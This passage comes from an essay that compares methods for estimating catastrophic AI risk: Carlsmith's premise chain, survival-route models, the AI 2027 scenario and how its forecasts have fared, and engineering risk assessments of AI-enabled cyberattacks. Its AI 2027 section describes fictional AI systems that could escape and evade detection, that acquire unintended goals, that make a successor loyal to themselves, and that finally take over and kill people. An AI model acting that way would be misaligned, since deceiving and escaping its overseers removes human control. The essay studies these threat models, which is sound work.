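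Carlsmith was unsure of the result. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, somebody without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He added only the new total to the report, so readers cannot tell from it which premises he had changed his mind about. Doubling premise 5 to 80 per cent would by itself have raised the total above 10 per cent.

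With a range that wide, people can also disagree about which figure to report. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, puts the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent, but warns that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. But the average is the right figure to use for a decision that nobody can repeat. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent should plan for about 5 per cent.

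### Where the reviewers disagreed

Reviewers disagreed about whether Carlsmith's estimate was too low or too high. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters at Good Judgment, a forecasting company, thought it was too high. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records on questions about world events. They first forecast alone, then challenged one another's views as a team, and gave their final figures in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

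| Premise | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |

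The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42 per cent chance that all three hold, twice his figure. They were much less worried than he was about what would happen after people had built dangerous systems and had reason to deploy them. Their figures for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent, and premise 5 alone accounts for a factor of 8 of that gap.

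Soares took the opposite view of the same premise. He thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so warnings would be rare. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He wrote that the coronavirus pandemic had cost ten trillion dollars, and that he did not expect the world to ban even gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, governments might well ban the relevant AI research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centers. Much of the gap between 0.2 and 69 per cent therefore depends on how governments and companies would respond to a disaster, which no test of an AI model can measure.

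Carlsmith considers premise 6, unlike the others, largely a matter of ethics. It raises the question of whether humanity's loss of control is a catastrophe in itself, which Barrett and Baum set aside. The first five premises alone give a probability of 0.5 per cent using the superforecasters' medians and 5.4 per cent using Carlsmith's figures.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat after seeing the results. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, their record was less proven on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for other thoughtful people worrying less than he did. These are fair reasons for caution, but they are weakest on premise 5, since forecasters who follow world events have plenty of experience judging how institutions react to a crisis.

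### Whether long chains push the answer down

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. People who want to look reasonably uncertain avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. If this keeps every answer near 50 per cent, a chain of *n* premises gives a total of about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, whatever its subject. That is 12.5 per cent for three premises and 1.6 per cent for six. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between those two figures, and Soares suspected that it came largely from the method. Soares's own estimate was also lower with more premises, at 77 per cent for a version with three and 69 per cent for all six, even though he was writing about the fallacy at the time.

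The error arises partly because forecasters fail to update on the earlier premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of world are equally likely. In the slow world, AI abilities grow gradually and people respond well, so premise 4 has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and premise 5 has a 10 per cent chance if premise 4 is true. In the fast world, the figures are 90 and 70 per cent. A forecaster who averages the two worlds at each step gets 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent.

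But a trillion-dollar failure is evidence for the fast world, which becomes three times as likely as the slow one. Premise 5 should therefore get a probability of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 55 per cent, and the chance that both premises hold is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33 per cent. The forecaster's answer is more than a quarter too low after two steps, and the error can grow with every further premise that depends on the same facts.

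The superforecasters' results look like an example of this, because their median for the whole argument was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. But such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. If three forecasters give two premises 10 and 90 per cent, 90 and 10 per cent, and 20 and 20 per cent, their totals are 9, 9 and 4 per cent. The median total is 9 per cent, but the median for each premise is 20 per cent, and the product of those medians is only 4 per cent. In answer to separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. This shorter chain gives 2.4 per cent, although part of the difference from 1 per cent must come from the extra 130 years.

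Carlsmith had anticipated the objection in his report, where he warned that a long chain of premises may bias the answer, but added that using only a few can hide how much an argument requires. He included a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent. In his reply to Soares, he argued that some predictions are conjunctions. One should multiply probabilities to estimate, for example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be in a shark's jaws when lightning strikes. For other predictions, the skill is in dividing the argument where the uncertainties are separate and making any shared cause its own premise.

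Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum for AI catastrophe, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail to cope. But he agreed that a fast takeoff or generally incompetent institutions could link several of his premises, and said he had been considering a higher figure for premise 5 for a similar reason. This answer is good in principle, but it raises a difficulty for his original estimate, which has no premise for either factor.

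Soares thought that shortening the chain was not enough and wanted a second chain, in which survival requires several conditions to hold. For example, survival to 2070 might require that humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, that alignment is fairly easy, and that researchers address the problem seriously and competently. At 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which he offered purely as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly objects that the report it reviews focuses on avoiding catastrophe when it should focus on reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

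Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. If they had a 40 per cent chance of surviving in that case, their total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 per cent to 53.5 per cent (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4). Soares's example leaves out other ways to survive, and Carlsmith's chain has the same problem with other ways to lose everything.

### Four routes to survival

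In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also begin with survival, but they argue that it could happen in any of four ways. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity prevents this by banning the necessary research. If AI does become extremely powerful, humanity could still survive through alignment, where the AI's own goals keep it from destroying humanity, or through oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals.

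Cappelen and colleagues find a difficulty with each route to human survival. AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country would gain from continuing to develop AI. Powerful AI may compete with people for resources and resist their plans to control it. Oversight of arbitrarily powerful AI would have to be arbitrarily reliable. The philosopher Rory Svarc objected to their pessimism about alignment, arguing that states with conflicting goals do not usually destroy one another. They replied that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, and that people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

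On this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four routes fail. The chance of destruction is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) if each route has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if each has a 90 per cent chance. To get below 1 per cent, an optimist would have to give every route about a 70 per cent chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence of this kind. They also warn that the result depends on whether the routes fail independently.

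These totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replies that the model leaves out worlds where people survive but AI takes so many of the resources that the average human life is miserable. It also leaves out gradual loss of resilience as a cause of catastrophe. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she compares this to a financial crisis, in which interconnected banks slowly run down their reserves until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. AI could weaken political, economic and military institutions in the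 same way without becoming extremely powerful, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. Early accidents might not lead to a ban either, because institutions can absorb shocks until they reach a tipping point.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition omits lasting misery, but doubt that this outcome is likely, because an AI that took resources until people were barely surviving would probably go on to take the rest. This dismisses the possibility too quickly. Elsewhere in the same response they imagine many AI systems bargaining over resources, and such a bargain could leave people with very little even if no system aimed for that result. They also say that if weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, that would not count as a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent, but a plateau then requires AI to remain too weak to ruin humanity even slowly,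 which makes a plateau less likely under their definition.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the list of routes by which humanity might survive is incomplete. For example, aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones. He therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. He treats the traditional method, which Carlsmith used, as giving a lower bound, and recommends combining the two.

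Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and are willing to add a fifth route. If it had a 90 per cent chance of failing, it would lower the 66 per cent estimate to 59 per cent. They doubt that they have missed much, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The comparison is weak because people have seen friends miss parties but have no experience of a civilization living through the arrival of superintelligent AI. Vredenburgh's objection also casts doubt on the upper bound, which holds only if every route that works actually keeps humanity safe.

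### Estimating in both directions

Carlsmith's chain and the four survival routes have the same logical form. If any one of his premises is false, the catastrophe he describes does not happen, just as any one successful route prevents catastrophe. A reader can still get very different totals from the two methods, because she judges a different set of claims in each. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for someone who gives each claim even odds, and for a skeptic who gives any specific claim about the future only 10 per cent.

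| Claims that the reader judges | 50% for each | 10% for each |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, all needed for catastrophe | 6% | 0.01% |
| Four routes, any one enough for survival | 6% | 66% |
| Four conditions, all needed for survival | 94% | 99.99% |

At even odds, the first two rows agree, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference between them. The skeptic's totals differ by a factor of more than 6,000 because she doubts catastrophe in one case and survival in the other. Cappelen and colleagues see the change of focus as an advantage because it makes people who dismiss AI risk as speculative defend their own expectations about survival. That is a fair point, but it does not make 66 per cent the better estimate. If a step toward catastrophe and the corresponding escape are exact opposites, their probabilities must add to 100 per cent, but the skeptic has given each 10 per cent.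 The third row, which is what Soares had in mind, replaces the AND gate below the catastrophe with an OR gate. That is a different claim about the world, so rewording should not make it agree with the others.

Carlsmith's appendix includes a positive version of his argument, which gives the probability that each premise is false. It puts the chance of avoiding the catastrophe at about 95 per cent, which matches his original estimate. The match could not have revealed a bias, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent and every figure is the original subtracted from 100. He said the exercise probably did little to prevent bias.

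A reader can make the test harder by giving the two sets of answers a few days apart. She first estimates the probability of each of the six premises in order and multiplies them. Later, without looking at her first answers, she estimates the chance that humanity escapes at each step, given that it has not escaped earlier. She then subtracts each answer from 100 per cent and multiplies the results. Suppose she agrees with Carlsmith on everything except premise 5. She first gives a 40 per cent chance that the damage grows until humanity loses power, and later gives a 30 per cent chance that people stop it before then. Her first answer leads to a total of 5 per cent and her second to 9 per cent. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent but add up to only 70, so she knows to reconsider premise 5.

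She could still make the same mistake in both chains, failing to update each premise's probability on the earlier steps. To catch this, she should write down a direct estimate of the overall probability before she begins. Good Judgment used a similar check in its survey, asking the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the figure they would have given directly. If her product is much lower than her direct estimate, she should look first at the later premises and ask what else would probably be true if the earlier ones held.

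## AI 2027: a detailed scenario and how its forecasts have fared

Carlsmith's six premises don't specify who does what, or when. A scenario adds these details by describing one possible future as a dated sequence of events. The best-known example for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to systems that outperform people at everything by the end of 2027.

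The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players choose moves for companies and governments. They also prepared background forecasts of when AI would automate coding, how fast progress would be after that, and what goals AI systems might have. Their first ending was the catastrophic one, which they had not been aiming for. They later wrote a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

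AI 2027 treats 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but its authors' median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, and still see an even chance that the technology will arrive after 2030.

### How OpenBrain loses control

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, when OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it could probably hack into servers, copy itself there and evade detection, but the team can't tell whether it would.

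Each model helps to build the next, and by the middle of 2027 most of the human researchers have little left to contribute. They supervise work they can no longer follow. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, has developed goals that differ from the ones OpenBrain wrote down. OpenBrain assigns it to design its successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 tries to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. The staff find evidence of this, but a Chinese rival is only months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

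In the "race" ending, development continues. Agent-5 wins the trust of OpenBrain and the U.S. government, takes over more and more of their work, and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, which TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarizes, OpenBrain switches to designs whose reasoning people can read, brings in outside researchers, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and the United States secures its cooperation by offering it resources in space.

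A fault tree of AI 2027's race ending would have an AND gate under the top event, because four things must all happen: AI automates research, Agent-4 acquires the wrong goals, people let it design its successor, and they carry on after the warning. People have probably already lost control by the time Agent-5 is running the company's research, years before anyone dies.

AI 2027 puts numbers on only part of its scenario. It makes dated predictions about computing power, benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and the progress multiplier. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. From 2027 the forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development, and by its estimate progress that year could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The Chinese leader's decision to nationalize AI research, the theft of OpenBrain's model and the committee's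 vote are narrative events. Each was carefully thought through, but AI 2027 gives no probability for any of them or for Agent-4's betrayal.

### The dispute over the timeline model

The 2027 date relied partly on a computer model of about 300 lines of code. One version extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems. This is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that the time horizon was doubling every few months. The AI Futures Project gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

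Much of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal (2025), criticizes this curve. To see why the curve matters so much, suppose that the first doubling takes five months and the goal is a task of 2,000 hours, about one working year.

| Length of task AI can do at the start | Months to reach 2,000 hours, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
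|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 | 34 |
| One minute | 84 | 42 |

Starting from an AI 60 times less capable delays the forecast date by two and a half years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about seven months on the superexponential curve. That curve also reaches tasks of infinite length after 50 months, whatever the starting capability. So the choice of curve nearly fixes the date, and evidence about what AI can do today hardly affects it. One argument for some acceleration is that a system that could do anything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks. But that argument gives no indication of when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

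Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, checked titotal's article for errors before it came out. He had also just released a revised model, which titotal said addressed some of the objections but left most unresolved. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and let critics examine them. This is a good reason to publish a model, but it gives readers little reason to trust the dates. In titotal's view, a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a record of fitting the data before anyone bases decisions on it.

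The AI Futures Project later conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

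### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's first chapters in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated the pace of change for each measured quantity and found that, overall, these quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

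| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged by category to keep those predictions from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 per cent. The time horizon was also hard to grade, because the result depends on the baseline. It had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained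 an error. The authors graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet.

In the scenario, rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, until December 2027. The authors used this method to estimate a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The calculation assumes that a pace measured while trends were fairly straight will still apply once AI is speeding up its own development, the period for which the authors had said their forecast was least certain.

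### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The authors' expectations have since moved in both directions. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated coder in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
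| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

Some of these changes came from new measurements and some from judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because newer models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

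The November revision followed a report by METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario.

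A multiplier of 1.7 for overall AI progress is well ahead of the story, even though the story has a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026. The story's multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. If the other half is unchanged, 1.9 for algorithms means only about 1.45 for progress as a whole.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given this result a probability below 4 per cent. They offered several explanations for the failure but reached no firm conclusion. The model was as unreliable as one would expect from titotal's criticism of its predecessor, though this time it predicted too little acceleration.

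In February, AI's effect on research looked behind schedule. The forecasters had by then lowered their estimate for early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Nine months later, the effect was five months ahead of schedule. Some of that change is probably real, but the two grades used different evidence. The February grade relied on a trial and staff surveys, while the November one relied on benchmark scores and METR's judgement of how much AI had contributed. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

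Other observers drew weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He argued that the tasks AI could complete there were far shorter than the scenario implied, and that their length had grown much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October. His findings don't directly contradict METR's report, which covered only Anthropic, because he had little data from that company. They are still a good reason not to apply one company's benchmark scores to the whole industry.

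### Why detail persuades

A vague prediction is more likely to come true than a detailed one, as Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose one route to catastrophe needs five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 33 per cent. To turn the steps into a story, a writer adds ten details, such as which country steals the model and how a committee votes. If each detail has a 90 per cent chance given everything before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵ × 0.9¹⁰, or 11 per cent.

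Readers often feel that a detailed scenario is more likely than a less detailed version of it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this conjunction effect in 1983. They had asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

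*AI 2027* gives reasons on nearly every page. In Jasmine Sun's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo said the events were his team's best guess at what would happen, but that they also had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite the text several times to make it more engaging. A reader who finds it gripping should discount some of that feeling. It would be equally wrong to dismiss the danger because the story is improbable. The 11 per cent in the example is the chance of one version of events, and the five steps could still happen with ten different details.

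### What the early chapters can and cannot test

A full story has to specify steps that a diagram can leave out. In Barrett and Baum's tree, containment fails if an AI escapes. In AI 2027, Agent-4 hardly needs to escape, because the company asks it to design its own successor and a rival gives the company a reason to hurry. One practical safeguard to examine is therefore who checks the training of a new model when an older model has done most of it.

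Dates also make it harder to claim vague successes. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario about the years to 2026, and Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, praises its accuracy. But Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both came in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted had not appeared. Dates also let critics respond with dated predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by one reader, predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of that year. METR's findings already cast doubt on that prediction.

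Real progress that matches the pace of the early chapters does not test the catastrophic ending, because both endings follow from those chapters. Every prediction the authors have graded fits the slowdown as well as the race. Suppose a reader gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and catastrophe a 30 per cent chance if progress was rapid. Her chance of catastrophe by this route was then 6 per cent. If the evidence of 2026 persuades her to raise the first figure to 70 per cent, that chance rises to 21 per cent, but the 30 per cent is still her original guess. To revise it, she needs to know whether training gives AI systems goals nobody intended, whether they can hide those goals, and whether companies stop when they find out.

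In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months. When the authors graded this detail, they found that the real lead in 2025 was two months at most. A real company that stopped on its own would therefore be overtaken much sooner than OpenBrain would.

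## Two risk-assessment procedures adapted from engineering

*AI 2027* follows one path to catastrophe in great detail. A company deciding whether to release an AI model has to consider many paths, and its assessors need a procedure that other people can repeat and check. Two research groups published such procedures in 2025, both adapted from the kind of analysis Rasmussen's team did on reactors. One group tried to cover every sort of harm and accepted rough answers, while the other picked a few narrow scenarios and estimated the damage in dollars.

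### A search through the properties of an AI system

The broader procedure comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain that assessors keep returning to the same few well-known dangers. They want assessors to work through the AI system's properties instead. They call these properties "aspects" and sort them into four groups.

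| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about | Human psychology |
| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Access to other software |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs | Individuals, society, the biosphere |

The first three groups cover sources of risk, and the fourth covers where the harm ends up. Each group branches through further levels down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues give some example hazards, but assessors have to add their own, with help from incident databases, catalogues from other fields and suggestions from language models.

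The search uses three techniques. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one aspect at the highest plausible level for the system, leaves the others as they are, and asks what harm becomes possible. In competence-incompetence analysis, she looks for harm from a system that succeeds at something nobody wants and for harm from one that fails at something people do want. Standard accuracy tests mostly catch incompetence, while Wisakanto and colleagues expect unwanted competence to do more damage. Finally, she looks for aspects that become more dangerous in combination.

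Bottleneck analysis is a little artificial, because AI capabilities tend to rise together, as Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. This matters little when assessors use the analysis to think of hazards, but it would matter more if they used it to estimate how likely those hazards were.

### One hazard, from the list to the report card

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the search with spear-phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for a particular person. They start from the phishing entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and add an AI version to their own list under knowledge of psychology and cognitive science. To continue the example through the remaining steps, suppose the company is assessing an assistant that reads its users' email and sends messages for them.

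If the assistant's knowledge of psychology were at its plausible maximum, it could write messages that even careful employees would trust. In the competence version of the hazard, a criminal asks for such a message and gets it. In the incompetence version, the assistant treats a fraudulent message as genuine and forwards confidential files. The assessor also finds that knowledge of psychology, which makes a message persuasive, interacts with access to the mailbox, which supplies the names and projects that make it believable.

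She then traces the path to harm in both directions. Going forward, she follows the message to a stolen password, the password to a theft, and many such thefts to a general loss of trust in email. Wisakanto and colleagues call the mechanisms by which harm spreads or grows "propagation operators." Going backward, she starts from a harm, such as a hospital losing its records, and asks which properties of the assistant could contribute to it. This may reveal a path she missed the first time, perhaps through an assistant with authority over staff accounts.

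The next step is to score the hazard. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the scoring system as a ten-level matrix. It combines the severity of the harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood that span orders of magnitude. For the likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short chain:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

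Tests might show that the assistant certainly has the capability, which makes that probability 1. If the assessor puts the chance of misuse between 0.1 and 1, and the chance of serious harm after misuse between 0.01 and 0.1, the result lies between 0.001 and 0.1. Each uncertain input spans a factor of 10, but the result spans a factor of 100 because the uncertainties multiply. Bands are suitable for rough estimates, but an assessor who has to choose a single band may imply more precision than her estimate supports.

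She records her evidence and assumptions for each estimate, and a workbook combines all the estimates into a report card. The categories overlap on purpose, so that assessors are less likely to miss a hazard. But the overlap makes it harder to add up the estimates, since the same fraud could be counted once under knowledge of psychology and again under the ability to persuade.

Murray and colleagues find the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues accept the loss of depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That rule is sensible for deciding what to study, but it helps less with a release decision that depends on whether a risk falls in one band or the next.

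### The cost of an attack, with and without AI

Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization, chose depth. They published their method in December 2025 and tested it on attackers who use AI to break into or disable computer systems. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of such attacks, all with the same formula:

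expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × harm per successful attack

Each *p* is the chance that the attacker completes one step, given that the previous step succeeded. Here is an invented attack with three steps.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 | × 1.25 |
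| Chance that all steps succeed | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 | × 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $27 million | × 2.7 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected harm almost triples. The figures without AI are the baseline, and the increase over them is the uplift. Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the individual increases to see where the uplift comes from. In this example, the higher chance of success accounts for about 41 per cent of the uplift.

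The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. The SaferAI team's classifications of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations. The team favored attacks that were common in the historical record and removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would hardly help. The nine remaining scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues admit that this selection leans toward the past and could miss, for example, an AI agent attacking a new kind of target by a new method. They thought such attacks would be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, but this justification becomes weaker the longer people use the models.

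The second step is to divide each attack into stages. The team took these from the 14 general tactics in the MITRE catalogue, keeping a tactic only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. Since every stage must succeed, an AND gate joins them. A stage may have several methods. If an attacker can try two methods that work independently 40 and 30 per cent of the time, an OR gate joins them and the chance of success is 58 per cent. If trying one rules out the other, the team uses what it calls a CHOICE gate, and the chance of success is at best 40 per cent.

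An OR gate in such a model normally includes a "leak", a small probability for methods that nobody has listed. The "other" boxes in Barrett and Baum's tree serve the same purpose. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. They partly made up for this by not breaking some stages down into separate methods, since an expert who estimates a whole stage can allow for methods she could not name.

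### A baseline and a test of its reviewer

The third step is to estimate the baseline from government and police reports, security companies' figures and past cases. These data are poor. Attackers publish little about their failures, victims often hide attacks, and sources disagree widely about the same statistic. Most of the figures were a few years old, which was an advantage because AI at the time had been too weak to help attackers much. In May 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the team's two benchmarks.

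An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test these reviews, the SaferAI team falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities one reviewer had to assess, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks.

The result is encouraging, but three detections by one person cannot establish that much. A reviewer who catches only 37 per cent of such errors will catch three in a row about one time in twenty. The test also measured only whether he noticed figures that contradicted what he already believed. If he and the team had both learned a wrong figure from the same industry report, he would probably have missed it.

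### From benchmark scores to probabilities

There is hardly any direct evidence of how much a better AI model would help an attacker, so in the fourth step the team chose benchmarks as a substitute. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team matched each part of an attack to the more relevant benchmark, though neither tests how well an AI model can deceive people.

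In the fifth step, experts connected the benchmarks to the formula. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete a given stage. They answered similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the harm. The answers give a value for each level of ability, so the team can assess a new AI model from its benchmark scores without interviewing the experts again. This stops working once AI models solve the whole benchmark, because the scores can no longer distinguish between them.

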